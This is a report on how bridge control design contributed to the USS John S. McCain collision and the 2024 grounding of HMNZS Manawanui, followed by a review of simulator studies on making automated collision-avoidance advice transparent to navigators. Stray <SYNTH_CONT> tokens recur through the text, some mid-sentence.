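The Navy blamed the people on the ship. In a statement published as USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017), it said that the collision "resulted primarily from complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance" and named poor knowledge of the control console as a major contributing factor.

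Considerable evidence supports this. The commanding officer had rejected his officers' advice to bring in a larger, more specialised team before the ship entered the strait because, according to Miller and colleagues, he wanted his crew to have another hour of sleep. The US Navy thought a collision would have been unlikely with that team in place. Two of the main officers on watch had missed the briefing for the passage. Nobody warned nearby ships by radio or whistle after the apparent loss of steering, and no one was checking what the lee helmsman did with the throttles.

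In its statement of probable cause, summarised in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the ship, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. Contributing causes were the crew's loss of situation awareness, their failure to follow the emergency procedure, and the use of backup manual mode.

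The crew's preparation supports the NTSB's view. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate were on loan from a cruiser with a different steering system. The ship's qualification standard did not require sailors to show that they could transfer control between stations. The chief petty officer responsible for training them had himself received 30 minutes to an hour of instruction. The 14 people on watch had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous day, and the lee helmsman said he had not slept the night before.

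The criticism "lack of procedural compliance" is therefore only partly fair. The crew did not follow their procedure for losing steering. But the written instructions on the bridge did not explain how to transfer steering between stations, and the system's technical manual did not explain how to link the throttles.

The Navy knew more about the system's weaknesses than its public statement suggested. Miller and colleagues point out that the Navy's wider review of recent accidents referred to "known vulnerabilities" in how the system shifted steering and thrust. The Navy nevertheless prosecuted the commanding officer and the chief petty officer, who both pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. It dropped a homicide charge against the commanding officer before his trial. The Navy also dismissed or forced out five more senior commanders, but by late 2019 nobody responsible for developing or deploying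 the system had faced any known consequences.

The NTSB concluded that the touch-screen controls "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision", but its statement of probable cause mentions design only indirectly, by referring to backup manual mode. The Seastreak investigators likewise called the panel's lights and sounds poorly designed but left them out of the probable cause. The official causes of both accidents therefore cover the captain, the training and the organisation, but include little about the equipment that misled the crew.

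Singapore's transport ministry, in a third investigation, also blamed insufficient action by the tanker's crew, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*. The NTSB disagreed, finding that the tanker's master could not reasonably have recognised the danger in time to avoid the collision. The Navy's timeline makes this plausible, since the ships were only about 340 metres apart a minute before the collision and nobody on the destroyer had told the tanker that anything was wrong.

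### Back to physical throttles

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the Navy. It asked for computer-assisted steering except in emergencies, written procedures for moving steering and thrust between all stations, and instructions for linking and unlinking the throttles. Sailors would have to demonstrate these tasks before they qualified. Two recommendations covered radio use and rest. Only one dealt directly with equipment design, asking the Navy to follow a published standard on designing marine systems for their users in future modernisation.

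The Navy had already warned all its destroyers that the system's flexibility created the "potential for inadvertent transfer of control". Miller and colleagues note that, in the same instructions, the Navy told captains to split steering and speed between two sailors whenever they used the system. The *McCain*'s commanding officer had ordered this arrangement, but the NTSB objected to his timing because he changed the set-up of critical controls while other ships were close by.

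The Navy went further than the NTSB on the throttles. It surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw the Navy's shipbuilding programmes, said the touch-screen system had become "overly complex" and belonged in the "just because you can doesn't mean you should" category. The Navy planned to fit the first physical throttles in the summer of 2020, starting with USS *Ramage*. They would complement the touch screens rather than replace them, according to Task & Purpose. By the end of 2019, the Navy planned to refit 32 destroyers over seven years and simplify their touch screens.

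There is good reason to expect crews to make fewer mistakes with physical throttles, although a survey of preferences does not show that they do. Naval Technology quotes the NTSB's explanation that an operator can confirm "either visually or by touch" whether mechanical throttles are working together. With mechanical levers on the *McCain*, an officer glancing across the bridge would have seen one pulled back and the other still forward. But the ship had large displays of shaft speed, visible from almost anywhere on the bridge, and still no one identified the mismatch for more than a minute. Levers would have helped most by letting the lee helmsman feel the difference as he moved them.

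Physical throttles would not have prevented the first error, the unnoticed transfer of steering. Levers also don't show by themselves what mode they are in or whether their station is in command. The *Seastreak Wall Street* had physical levers, and it crashed even though its captain pulled them in the right direction.

### Saying who has control

Pilots have long had a drill for handing over control. In the version the US Federal Aviation Administration teaches, the pilot giving up control says "You have the flight controls", the other replies "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats "You have the flight controls". Pilots call this a positive exchange of control because neither has to assume that the other is flying.

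The loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows how the lack of such an exchange can add to confusion. As the aircraft fell towards the Atlantic, the co-pilot in the left seat took over the controls, and the other co-pilot took them back almost immediately without saying so. The two side-sticks did not move together, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. This happened late in an emergency with other causes, and a proper handover might not have saved the aircraft. But it closely resembles what happened on the *McCain*, where steering went from After Steering to the helm and back again in 26 seconds.

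A spoken exchange alone would not have prevented the *McCain*'s first error. If the helmsman had said "I have steering, you have speed" and the lee helmsman had repeated it, they would have agreed but both been wrong. Such an exchange establishes only who is supposed to have control, so crews also need to check which station actually has it. They can read out the station named on the screen, then move the control slightly and watch for a response.

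According to Miller and colleagues, the helmsman turned the wheel a little each way, saw no change in course and called out a loss of steering. By the Navy's timeline, he did this within about 20 seconds of steering moving to another station, which was quick for a sailor who had joined the Navy six months earlier. The bridge crew had no habit of asking whether another station had the steering before declaring a failure.

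Closed-loop communication applies the same principle to orders. A helmsman already repeats each order aloud, and the officer who gave it confirms that the repetition is correct. This catches misheard orders if the officer listens. In a 1986 report for NASA, William Monan examined aviation incidents in which pilots repeated an instruction wrongly and the controller failed to notice.

Repeating an order does not show that the machine has carried it out, either. The lee helmsman could have repeated "slow to 10 knots" perfectly and still slowed only one shaft. A report of the result, such as "port shaft 44, starboard shaft 87", would have exposed the mistake. The fourth officer on the *Crown Princess* gave this kind of report when he warned that the rudders were to port, but the second officer's response shows that even accurate feedback may not be enough for someone under severe stress.

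### Training the bridge team

Bridge resource management training teaches officers to share tasks among everyone on the bridge, speak up when something looks wrong and keep a shared understanding of what the ship is doing. The shipping industry adapted it in the early 1990s from crew resource management, similar training for airline pilots, and the 2010 amendments to the STCW convention made it a required competence for ships' officers.

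Both accidents had problems that such training is meant to address. The mate of the *Seastreak Wall Street* was a qualified captain but had nothing to do. On the *McCain*, three officers gave the commanding officer sound advice about extra crew, and he overruled them. Later, at 05:22:45, he began giving speed orders without announcing that he had taken over, although Navy procedure required him to announce it. By then it was unclear both who was giving the manoeuvring orders and which station was steering.

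The evidence that this kind of training works is stronger in aviation than in shipping. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of crew resource management training. Trainees generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, but the reviewers could not establish that it had made organisations safer. Accidents are so rare that any effect on their number is hard to detect.

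The most relevant maritime study, by Paul O'Connor in 2011, found no significant difference in knowledge or attitudes between US Navy officers who had taken the service's bridge resource management course and officers who had not. The study covered only one course and did not measure how the officers behaved on a bridge, but it suggests that requiring a course is not enough. For the *McCain*'s crew, a team exercise on the ship's own console would have been more useful than general advice about teamwork, because it could have included an unexpected transfer of steering.

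### Showing who has control

Better equipment can make these habits easier. On the *McCain*, a large sign visible from every seat could have shown which station controlled the steering and which controlled each shaft. On the *Seastreak Wall Street*, different sounds for completed and expired transfers would have let the captain hear whether he had control, and a repeated reminder while backup mode was on might have helped him understand why the ferry was speeding up. Engineers can look for such gaps before an accident by working through each way a transfer could go wrong.

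The controls can also show what the system is doing. *Design of computerized system contributed to the death of ten USN sailors* (2019), a commentary on the *McCain* report, points out that in some aircraft the autopilot physically moves the throttles and linked control yokes let each pilot feel the other's inputs, and it suggests the same for ships. If the *McCain*'s two wheels had moved together, the helmsman might have felt that steering was controlled from the next seat. With motor-driven levers on the *Seastreak Wall Street*, the captain would not have had to match their positions by hand, but would still have needed to know the mode.

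Only one station at a time controlled the *McCain*'s steering. For more than two minutes that station was the lee helm, where the sailor did not know that he could steer. A rule against exercising control from two places at once, such as the one in the 2026 code for autonomous ships, does not address this problem.

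## HMNZS Manawanui, 2024: an autopilot left on and a fault that did not exist

The helmsman of the *John S. McCain* reported a loss of steering when another station had taken control. Seven years later, officers on the New Zealand survey ship HMNZS *Manawanui* also wrongly concluded that their controls had failed when the ship was still on autopilot.

The *Manawanui* struck a reef off the south coast of Upolu, Samoa, on the evening of 5 October 2024, then caught fire and sank the next morning. All 75 people on board survived. It was the first ship the Royal New Zealand Navy had lost in peacetime. The loss cost about NZ$120 million, including the clean-up, according to PINA's *Commander Yvonne Gray and two other Navy officers charged over sinking* (2026).

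The Navy set up a Court of Inquiry, which gathers evidence but cannot find anyone guilty. It released interim findings in November 2024 and a final report in April 2025. The times below come from the final report, the New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry*, which draws on 64 witnesses and the ship's voyage data recorder.

### How the thrusters worked

The *Manawanui* steered with two azimuth thrusters, propeller units that rotate to push in any direction. An officer could turn the ship by angling them to one side, or brake by rotating them to push astern.

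When the ship was "in hand", the Navy's term for manual control, both thrusters followed the controls on the bridge. On autopilot, the port thruster stayed in line with the ship while the starboard thruster moved to hold the heading. An officer could still move the controls, and the recorder stored the angles he ordered, but the thrusters did not rotate to match.

The controls probably still set the thrusters' power. As the officer of the watch raised it from 40 to 100 per cent, both thrusters were still pushing ahead, and the ship accelerated from about 6 knots to 10.7. If the controls did set the power, his attempt to brake drove the ship towards the reef faster, much as the captain's attempt to brake had driven the *Seastreak Wall Street* towards its pier.

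### From a routine turn to the reef

The ship was surveying uncharted water near Sinalei Reef before a Commonwealth summit in Samoa. It worked back and forth in lanes, turning often, and the crew switched between autopilot and manual control four times from 17:46 to 18:13. A wind of 20 to 25 knots was pushing the ship roughly towards the shore.

At 18:11 the ship turned to a heading of 340°, towards land. This was the first part of a turn to starboard that should have brought it round to the east.

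| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | The ship goes into autopilot |
| 18:13:36 | The officer of the watch and his supervisor discuss machinery breakdown drills |
| 18:14:47 | The officer orders a turn to starboard, but the thrusters do not follow |
| 18:15:20 | An ECDIS alarm starts to sound, and nobody comments on it |
| 18:15:53 | The officer orders the thrusters to 90° and raises the power to about 75 per cent |
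| 18:15:57 | He reports "no steering to starboard" |
| 18:16:43 | He orders thrust astern at 80 per cent power |
| 18:16:55 | The supervisor calls the commanding officer to the bridge |
| 18:17:00 | The officer orders full power, and both thrusters still push ahead |
| 18:17:20 | The commanding officer arrives |
| 18:17:59 | The ship first hits the reef |
| 18:18:23 | The officer says he has shut down the engines |
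| 18:19:30 | The ship is almost stationary |
| 18:27:34 | Someone asks whether to take the ship "out of auto" |
| 18:27:40 | The crew disengage the autopilot |
| 18:28:00 | The thrusters respond to the controls |

The ship ran onto the reef a little over three minutes after the officer's first failed order, but the crew took almost 13 minutes from that order to find the cause.

After first touching the reef, the ship travelled another 365 metres. The interim announcement, the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), gave 635 metres, and gCaptain printed that figure beside a conversion to 400 yards. Since 400 yards is 366 metres, someone probably transposed two digits. The recorder also favours the smaller figure. The ship came almost to rest in 91 seconds, so to cover 635 metres it would have needed an average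 speed of

635 ÷ 91 = 7.0 metres per second, or 13.6 knots.

It was travelling at only 10.7 knots when it struck.

### Two explanations for one symptom

When the officer first ordered the turn, he could tell only that the ship kept going straight. Either the thruster controls had failed or the autopilot was still on. The table compares how well each explanation fits the evidence.

| Evidence | If the thruster controls had failed | If the autopilot was on |
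|---|---|---|
| The ship did not turn when ordered | Expected | Expected |
| Neither thruster followed its orders | Possible, but would need two faults or a shared one | Expected |
| The heading stayed near 340° in a strong wind | Unlikely to last | Expected |
| The ship sped up when the officer added power | Possible if only the rotation had failed | Expected if the controls still set the power |
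| Result of switching to manual control | No change | The thrusters respond |

The steady heading was a clue that the autopilot was on. With jammed thrusters, the ship would probably have wandered in that wind, whereas an autopilot would correct for it. But an officer trying to turn the ship would naturally see the steady heading as the problem rather than as evidence of its cause.

Switching to manual control was the decisive check and also the first step on the bridge's emergency card for a thruster control failure. If that did not work, the second step was to take all thrust off the affected thruster. The officer kept adding power instead of following the card, which would have worked without a correct diagnosis. The first step would have restored control, and the second would have removed the thrust pushing the ship ahead.

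When the crew eventually switched off the autopilot, the thrusters responded within about 20 seconds. Two minutes before the ship hit the reef, the officer reported that he had no steering, so checking the autopilot then would probably have left him time to turn or stop.

### Why the wrong explanation lasted

A thruster failure was plausible. The ship had left New Zealand a week earlier, a day late because of a real thruster defect. The officer and his supervisor had also been talking about machinery breakdowns about a minute before the turn. The officer told the Court that a question from the supervisor, probably asked during this conversation, had distracted him. The Court thought the question should not have distracted him, but that the supervisor could have chosen a better time to ask it.

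The officer may also have remembered switching to manual control for earlier turns and assumed he had done so again. The Court's timeline does not record anyone announcing the last change to autopilot.

He then ordered a larger angle, more power, and finally thrust astern. None of these orders would have turned or stopped the ship, whether the cause was the autopilot or a fault, so he could not learn from their failure which it was, although it must have felt like confirmation of a fault.

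Research on other emergencies suggests this is common. In 1984 David Woods analysed 99 simulated emergencies handled by experienced crews from nuclear power plants. The crews noticed about half of their mistakes in carrying out actions but none of their wrong diagnoses, which only people from outside the crew noticed. Woods and Véronique De Keyser later called such failures to revise a first assessment "fixation errors". One pattern they described was "everything but that", in which people try many remedies but never consider the right one.

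Time pressure appears to make a first explanation harder to abandon. In a 1983 experiment, Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund found that people who had to judge someone quickly gave more weight to what they had learned first. Judging a stranger from a description is very different from steering a ship, so this is only indirect evidence.

Time pressure also explains the three minutes before the grounding better than the ten minutes after it. Woods's results suggest that newcomers would spot the error, but the several people who came to the bridge came to help with a breakdown. The officer told the commanding officer that he had full astern on and the ship was not stopping. The controls were set to full astern, but the thrusters were not at full astern. At 18:18:49 a machinery breakdown was announced to the whole ship over the loudspeakers. Engineers checked the thruster room, someone looked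 over the stern for obstructions, and someone else tried the backup controls.

By then the officer had shut down the engines. For at least part of this time, the thrusters may have failed to respond because they had no power, which would have made the wrong diagnosis seem even more plausible.

A report of the symptoms and the mode might have helped the newcomers more, such as "heading steady on 340, thrusters not following the controls, autopilot on or off unknown". This leaves the cause open and gives the listener something to check.

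### Human error and twelve other factors

Rear Admiral Garin Golding, the head of the Navy, attributed the grounding to "a series of human errors" when he announced the interim findings. The crew had not realised that the autopilot was on. They diagnosed a thruster failure but did not make the check that this diagnosis required.

The final report kept this conclusion and added twelve contributing factors, listed in the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025). Several concern people: training and experience, supervision, leadership, distraction and haste. Others concern preparation: survey planning, risk management, getting the ship and crew ready for the task, and approving the ship for its role. The rest are poor instructions, violations of existing instructions, and "hollowness", the Navy's word for gaps in its workforce.

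The two reports are therefore consistent. The Court used "direct cause" for something without which the accident would not have happened, and "contributing factor" for something that made it more likely. It decided against a root cause analysis because looking for one or two underlying causes could obscure the interaction of many factors. Golding had also said in November that the Court would examine contributing factors in its second phase. Still, someone who read only the interim announcement would have learned what the bridge crew did wrong but very little about why they were so poorly prepared.

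None of the three officers most responsible for the ship's safety that evening was properly qualified on it. The Navy requires a "platform endorsement", a certificate that an officer understands a particular ship's systems and handling. The commanding officer had led the ship since December 2022 without one. The supervisor also lacked one and had not completed all the thruster courses. The officer of the watch had one, but the Court found that he was not eligible for it because he had not completed the required courses.

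The crew also lacked practice, as the ship had not completed a work-up, the intensive training that prepares a crew to operate together, since entering naval service. The crew had planned engineering breakdown drills for that morning but did not hold them because the ship was too close to the reef. The supervisor's role was poorly defined, and the Court found that he did not understand the ship well enough to supervise the officer. His suggestions on the recording, including using the bow thruster and turning the other way, were ways to cope with a failed control rather than to check whether it had failed.

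Better training would probably have helped, but the evidence is mixed. Two officers with valid endorsements reached the bridge, one with the commanding officer and one soon after the grounding, yet nobody switched off the autopilot for about ten minutes. Knowing how the system worked was apparently not enough once everyone treated the problem as a breakdown.

The planning failures left less time to notice that the autopilot was on. The surveyor in charge was doing the job for the first time and was not qualified for it. The survey team produced no written plan despite weeks of notice, and the ship's electronic chart system held no navigation plan for the survey. In open water, an officer could have forgotten the autopilot for a quarter of an hour without harm, but the ship was about half a nautical mile from a reef and heading towards it, so the officer on board had only minutes to notice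 the mistake.

### What the inquiry said about design

The Court found no evidence of a loss of power or a failure of the steering or controls. So the equipment worked, but it may still have been hard to use correctly. Neither the twelve factors nor the recommendations, which range from risk management to life rafts, address the design of the bridge controls.

Golding came closest to this report's subject when he said that differences between the fleet's ships forced people to adapt to new procedures each time they transferred. The *Manawanui* was a converted Norwegian offshore vessel, so its bridge probably differed a good deal from those of the Navy's other ships.

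The Navy released a photograph of the bridge that marked the autopilot button and the thruster controls, which gCaptain reprinted. But the public version of the final report leaves out parts of the Court's analysis of the cause, and its published findings do not specify where the autopilot indicator was or how clearly it showed the mode. This makes it hard to judge how much opacity contributed. The officers may have missed an obvious sign, such as a bright light beside the controls, or the only sign may have been a small lamp among many others, which would make the accident more like that of the *Seastreak Wall Street*.

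The lack of a specific warning was a weakness regardless of the indicator. For more than three minutes, the thrusters did not respond to the officer's orders, and the recorder captured both the ordered and the actual angles. A system with access to both could have sounded a warning that the autopilot was on and the steering controls were inactive.

Another option would be for the autopilot to switch off when an officer moves the controls, as a car's cruise control does when the driver brakes. This would have saved the *Manawanui*, but an accidental knock could then leave a ship with nobody steering while its officers believed the autopilot was on. A warning avoids that risk, but the crew might ignore it as they do other alarms. On the *Manawanui*, the ECDIS alarm began more than two and a half minutes before the grounding, and nobody commented on it.

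The Court had to infer the mode at each moment from the thrusters' movements, which suggests that the voyage data recorder did not store it directly. Recording the mode would be a simple improvement for any ship where the same controls can be active or inactive depending on the mode.

### Changes and charges

The Navy paused its survey work during the inquiry. By April 2025 it had audited training, reviewed its risk management, updated its procedures for critical incidents and set up a team to make its plans and procedures more consistent. These steps address many of the Court's criticisms, but not the possibility that an officer on another ship will mistake an active control mode, such as autopilot, for a fault.

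Three officers have faced charges in the Court Martial of New Zealand since March 2026, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Charges laid in relation to the loss of HMNZS Manawanui* (2026). The trial had no date when that statement was published. PINA reported that the officer of the watch is charged with negligently causing the loss of the ship by turning towards the reef and failing to disengage the autopilot in time. The supervisor is charged with poor supervision. The commanding officer, Commander Yvonne Gray, is charged over her absence from the bridge near a known reef and the lack of a plan for the survey's risks. Gray has indicated through her lawyer that she will defend the charges.

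Negligently causing the loss of a ship carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison, according to RNZ's *Naval officers charged over HMNZS Manawanui sinking 'unprecedented'* (2026). The defence analyst John Battersby says in PMN's *Manawanui court martial announced as Safata still faces fallout from sinking* that the inquiry considered systemic factors, while the court martial will focus on individual responsibility.

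The New Zealand Defence Force's letter *OIA 2025 5522 Manawanui Investigations* explains that the law bars the use of the Court's findings as evidence against anyone in other proceedings, so the prosecution will have to prove its case without them. An officer who does not know the autopilot is on cannot decide to switch it off, so the charge against the officer of the watch may depend on whether he should have known. If so, the court martial will need evidence about what the bridge showed him.

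## Simulator experiments on explaining automated collision avoidance

The officers of the *Manawanui* mainly needed to know that the autopilot was on. A system that plans manoeuvres to avoid collisions poses a harder problem, because an officer may see that it is about to turn 30° to starboard and still not know whether the turn is sensible.

Researchers have used simulators, videos and still images to try several ways of explaining automated collision-avoidance choices to navigators. There is fairly good evidence that explanations help people understand a system that is working properly, but much less that they help people reject a bad manoeuvre, which is the main reason for having a person supervise.

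### Distance and time at closest approach

Collision avoidance usually starts with the distance at closest approach, which is how near two ships will come if both keep their course and speed, and the time to closest approach, which is how long they will take to get there. Ships' radars already calculate both, and *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review of avoidance methods, calls them conventional indicators of collision risk.

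Let *r* be the other ship's position relative to one's own ship, and *v* its relative velocity. Then

t = −(r·v) ÷ (v·v)

d = |r + vt|.

Suppose a ship is heading north at 12 knots. Another ship is 3 miles to the east and 4 miles to the north, heading west at 12 knots. Writing east before north, the relative position is (3, 4) and the relative velocity is (−12, −12), so

t = −(3 × −12 + 4 × −12) ÷ (12² + 12²) = 84 ÷ 288 = 0.292 hours, or 17.5 minutes.

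In that time the relative position changes by 3.5 miles in each direction, to (−0.5, 0.5). The distance is then √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 miles.

The other ship is approaching from starboard, so the COLREGs require the northbound ship to give way and, if possible, to avoid crossing ahead. Suppose its officer also wants to pass at least 1.5 miles away. The table compares some options.

| Action | Time to closest approach | Distance | Ship that crosses ahead |
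|---|---|---|---|
| Keep course and speed | 17.5 minutes | 0.71 miles | The other ship |
| Turn 15° to starboard | 15.2 minutes | 1.35 miles | The other ship |
| Turn 30° to starboard | 13.3 minutes | 1.96 miles | The other ship |
| Turn 30° to port | 24.8 minutes | 0.60 miles | The northbound ship |
| Slow to 6 knots | 20.0 minutes | 2.24 miles | The other ship |

These figures assume that the ship turns or slows instantly, which is a tolerable simplification for a modest turn but a poor one for halving the speed of a large ship. If the officer waits more than about six minutes, the 30° turn will no longer give 1.5 miles.

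### How a system chooses a manoeuvre

The simplest systems apply rules that programmers wrote in advance. In this encounter, the software might check that the other ship is crossing from starboard and will pass within 1.5 miles, then order a starboard turn. It can display the rule that actually determined the turn. But writing rules for every situation is difficult. The COLREGs use terms such as "ample time", which leave much to a seafarer's judgement, and their steering rules mostly describe meetings between two ships. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* lists interpreting the COLREGs and translating them into algorithms as continuing challenges.

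Other systems use optimisation. They predict the path that each possible manoeuvre would produce, calculate a penalty for it and choose the manoeuvre with the lowest total penalty. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) used a planner of this kind that Tor Arne Johansen and colleagues first described in 2016. It generates paths by adding fixed changes of course and speed to the autopilot's orders. For each path it adds up seven penalties, which cover collision risk, compliance with the COLREGs, departures from the planned course and speed, and changes from the previous manoeuvre. It repeats the calculation every five seconds.

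To illustrate the principle, suppose a much simpler planner tests turns in steps of 15°. It adds 200 penalty points for each mile by which the passing distance falls short of 1.5 miles, and one point for each degree of turn.

| Manoeuvre | Cost of passing too close | Cost of turning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep course | 158 | 0 | 158 |
| 15° to starboard | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| 30° to starboard | 0 | 30 | 30 |
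| 30° to port | 180 | 30 | 210 |

The planner chooses a turn of 30° to starboard and can display every number behind that choice. The penalty of 200 points a mile is the designer's judgement, and the numbers don't show whether it is reasonable. They also don't show the options the planner never tested, such as a 19° turn, which would just meet the 1.5-mile limit and incur only 19 penalty points.

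A learned policy is harder to explain. Reinforcement learning trains a neural network on many simulated encounters, rewarding safe passages and penalising near misses. The network converts information about the traffic directly into a course or rudder order. Researchers had applied this method to uncrewed boats by 2020, and some had built the COLREGs into the rewards.

Such a network can produce a turn without looking up a rule or comparing alternatives. The basis for the turn is spread across a great many numerical settings. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes the result as a "black box" that operators and nearby seafarers struggle to understand or predict. A separate program could correctly calculate that a 15° turn would give 1.35 miles, but this would not show that the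 network had rejected the 15° turn for that reason.

### Three versions of the same advice

A system can present the 30° turn as a bare instruction, such as "alter course to 030°", without showing the officer which ship prompted it. In an earlier simulator study, *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships*, navigators were given little more than this. They saw a suggested route drawn on the ECDIS and were asked what else they needed to interpret it.

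A version that gives reasons might read: "Ship crossing from starboard will pass at 0.71 miles in 17.5 minutes. Limit is 1.5 miles. Alter course to 030° to pass astern at 1.96 miles." The officer can check each part against the radar and the view from the window, and will know the advice is wrong if there is no ship to starboard.

A contrastive explanation compares the proposal with an alternative that the officer might have preferred. For example, it could answer "why not 15°?" by stating that a 15° turn would give a passing distance of 1.35 miles, 0.15 miles short of the limit. The officer can then judge whether that shortfall is acceptable. With shallow water to starboard, an officer might reasonably accept it and make the smaller turn.

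How much the officer learns from an explanation depends on which alternative it compares with the chosen action. Comparing 30° with 15° does not explain why the system chose 30° over 20°, which would give a passing distance of 1.56 miles. For the simple planner above, the reason would be that it tests only multiples of 15°. Passing distance cannot explain why the system did not slow the ship, because slowing would give more distance than turning. That explanation would have to mention the time a large ship needs to lose speed, or the drawbacks of leaving its planned speed.

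Jose and colleagues developed a program that produces such comparisons automatically. It runs the planner ahead of time, in five-second steps, until the planner first departs from the planned route. The program then compares the proposed manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative, such as the lowest-cost turn to port. It finds the costs on which the proposal does better, picks the one with the biggest difference, and translates it into a term navigators use. For example, a lower collision cost becomes a larger distance at closest approach.

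This makes the message short but one-sided. In the table above, the 30° turn lowers the cost for passing distance by 30 points and raises the cost for turning by 15. The method would report only the reduction, because it defines an explanation as including only the costs that the proposal lowers.

### What a transparent display contains

The most widely used framework for these displays is the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. An agent here is software that pursues a goal with some independence. The model's levels follow Endsley's division of situation awareness into perceiving, understanding and predicting.

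| Level | What the display shows | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's present state, goal and planned action | Turning to 030° to give way |
| 2 | The reasoning behind the plan and the limits on it | A ship from starboard would pass at 0.71 miles, inside the 1.5-mile limit |
| 3 | The expected result and its uncertainty | Passing at 1.96 miles in about 13 minutes, if the other ship keeps its course and speed |

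The levels are cumulative, so a level 3 display also includes the first two. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found that 8 of the 17 experiments they reviewed had used the model. However, the levels are imprecise, and earlier reviewers had noticed that researchers disagreed about which information belonged at which level.

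*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) arranges the information differently for ships. The first layer shows the decision, because a supervisor first wants to know whether the system is going to avoid the collision. It draws the ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes on a radar picture and marks whether the plan is to give way. The second layer adds the analysis by colouring the most dangerous ship red, labelling the type of encounter, and drawing a ring that shows where there is room to manoeuvre. The last layer adds the inputs, including every ship the system has identified and the status of its sensors.

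This order suits an officer in a hurry, but it puts the evidence of bad data in the last layer. If the system is using a false AIS course, the first two layers will show a clear but mistaken plan. The first layer therefore needs to show a change of data source, even when it leaves out the rest of the sensor information.

### What navigators gained

The largest of these experiments with qualified navigators is in Koen van de Merwe's 2024 doctoral thesis. He first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they used, then designed the displays with the help of five. In the experiment, 34 navigators supervised an automated collision-avoidance system with different amounts of information on the screen. Transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance, but not their mental workload. The University of South-Eastern Norway's *Public defense* (2024), a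 summary of the thesis, describes the effect as better understanding and awareness of the system.

The experiment is useful evidence because it was a controlled comparison with practising navigators. Van de Merwe and colleagues prepared 70 realistic traffic situations, half with obstacles that limited the ship's choice of manoeuvre. The situations were simplified: the ship was never in conflict with more than one other vessel at a time, and there was no bad weather or technical failure. The experiment is therefore better evidence that navigators could follow what a working system was doing than that they would notice it going wrong.

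Later simulator experiments had less consistent results. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) tested labels, diagrams and simulations of future movements on nautical students and licensed navigators. They measured situation awareness with a standard technique, freezing the simulator and asking participants about the traffic. Participants preferred the displays that helped them predict what would happen next. But the added information did not improve all levels of awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. People may like predictive displays partly because they don't have to make the predictions themselves, which would leave them more vulnerable when the display is wrong.

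Experiments in other industries have had similar results. Of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review, 9 measured situation awareness; some showed an improvement and others showed no effect. None of the 17 was about ship navigation, and 12 used students or other people without professional experience of the task.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, by Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson, was an exception. It describes three experiments with licensed nuclear power plant operators. When automation controlled individual components, operators performed better if its activity was shown next to those components. When an automated agent ran whole procedures and displayed its activities on separate screens, the benefits disappeared. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators with those screens even detected fewer abnormal changes in the plant.

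A collision-avoidance system is more like that agent than an automated valve, because it carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal and its supervisor has to watch the outside world as well as the software. However, the separate screens may partly explain the result, which is a reason to put explanations on the radar or chart the officer is already using.

### Four officers judge contrastive explanations

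Jose and colleagues showed their explanations to four experienced officers, who all held or had held certificates for senior positions on board. Each officer watched four videos of simulated traffic on a ferry route, two with a single approaching ship and two with several. The screen showed the planner's proposal, the original route and one alternative, with a short reason for preferring the proposal to each of the other two. The officers could pause and rewind the video before accepting or declining the proposal.

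The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in a scenario where two ships were approaching head-on. Those officers wanted to contact the other vessels and agree on a manoeuvre that would break one of the COLREGs. The planner could not communicate with other ships, so no explanation of its costs could have resolved their objection. But the explanation may still have served its purpose if it showed them that the planner had not considered an option available to them.

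The officers rated the explanations on scales from 0 to 10 and generally found them useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning. They were less sure that the information was sufficient for deciding whether to accept a manoeuvre. Several wanted the explanations to compare the manoeuvre with different alternatives, and three wanted to choose the alternative themselves. One saw little point in comparisons with slowing down, because ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision.

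The paper's conclusion that the study "demonstrated" an effective method is too strong. Every officer saw the explanations in every trial, so nobody knows what they would have decided without them. The trials also gave the planner perfect information about the other ships, included no shallow water, and simulated an agile 8-metre boat. Jose and colleagues warn that some of the enthusiasm may have come from novelty. The officers' criticisms are more useful, since four experienced officers are enough to discover that an explanation omits something important.

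### A survey with mocked-up advice

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026) reports on an online survey that 166 people opened between December 2025 and April 2026. Of these, 66 finished it, and about half of those who finished were captains or officers of the watch.

Participants imagined themselves as a master called late to the bridge. They looked at chart and AIS images of a developing encounter and wrote down what they would do. They then saw the same images with an assistant's decision and scores for how much "speed" and "rudder" had influenced it. The researchers had made the decisions and scores by hand, and these were always correct. One scenario was a straightforward encounter, and the other added four ships, a fishing boat and a buoy.

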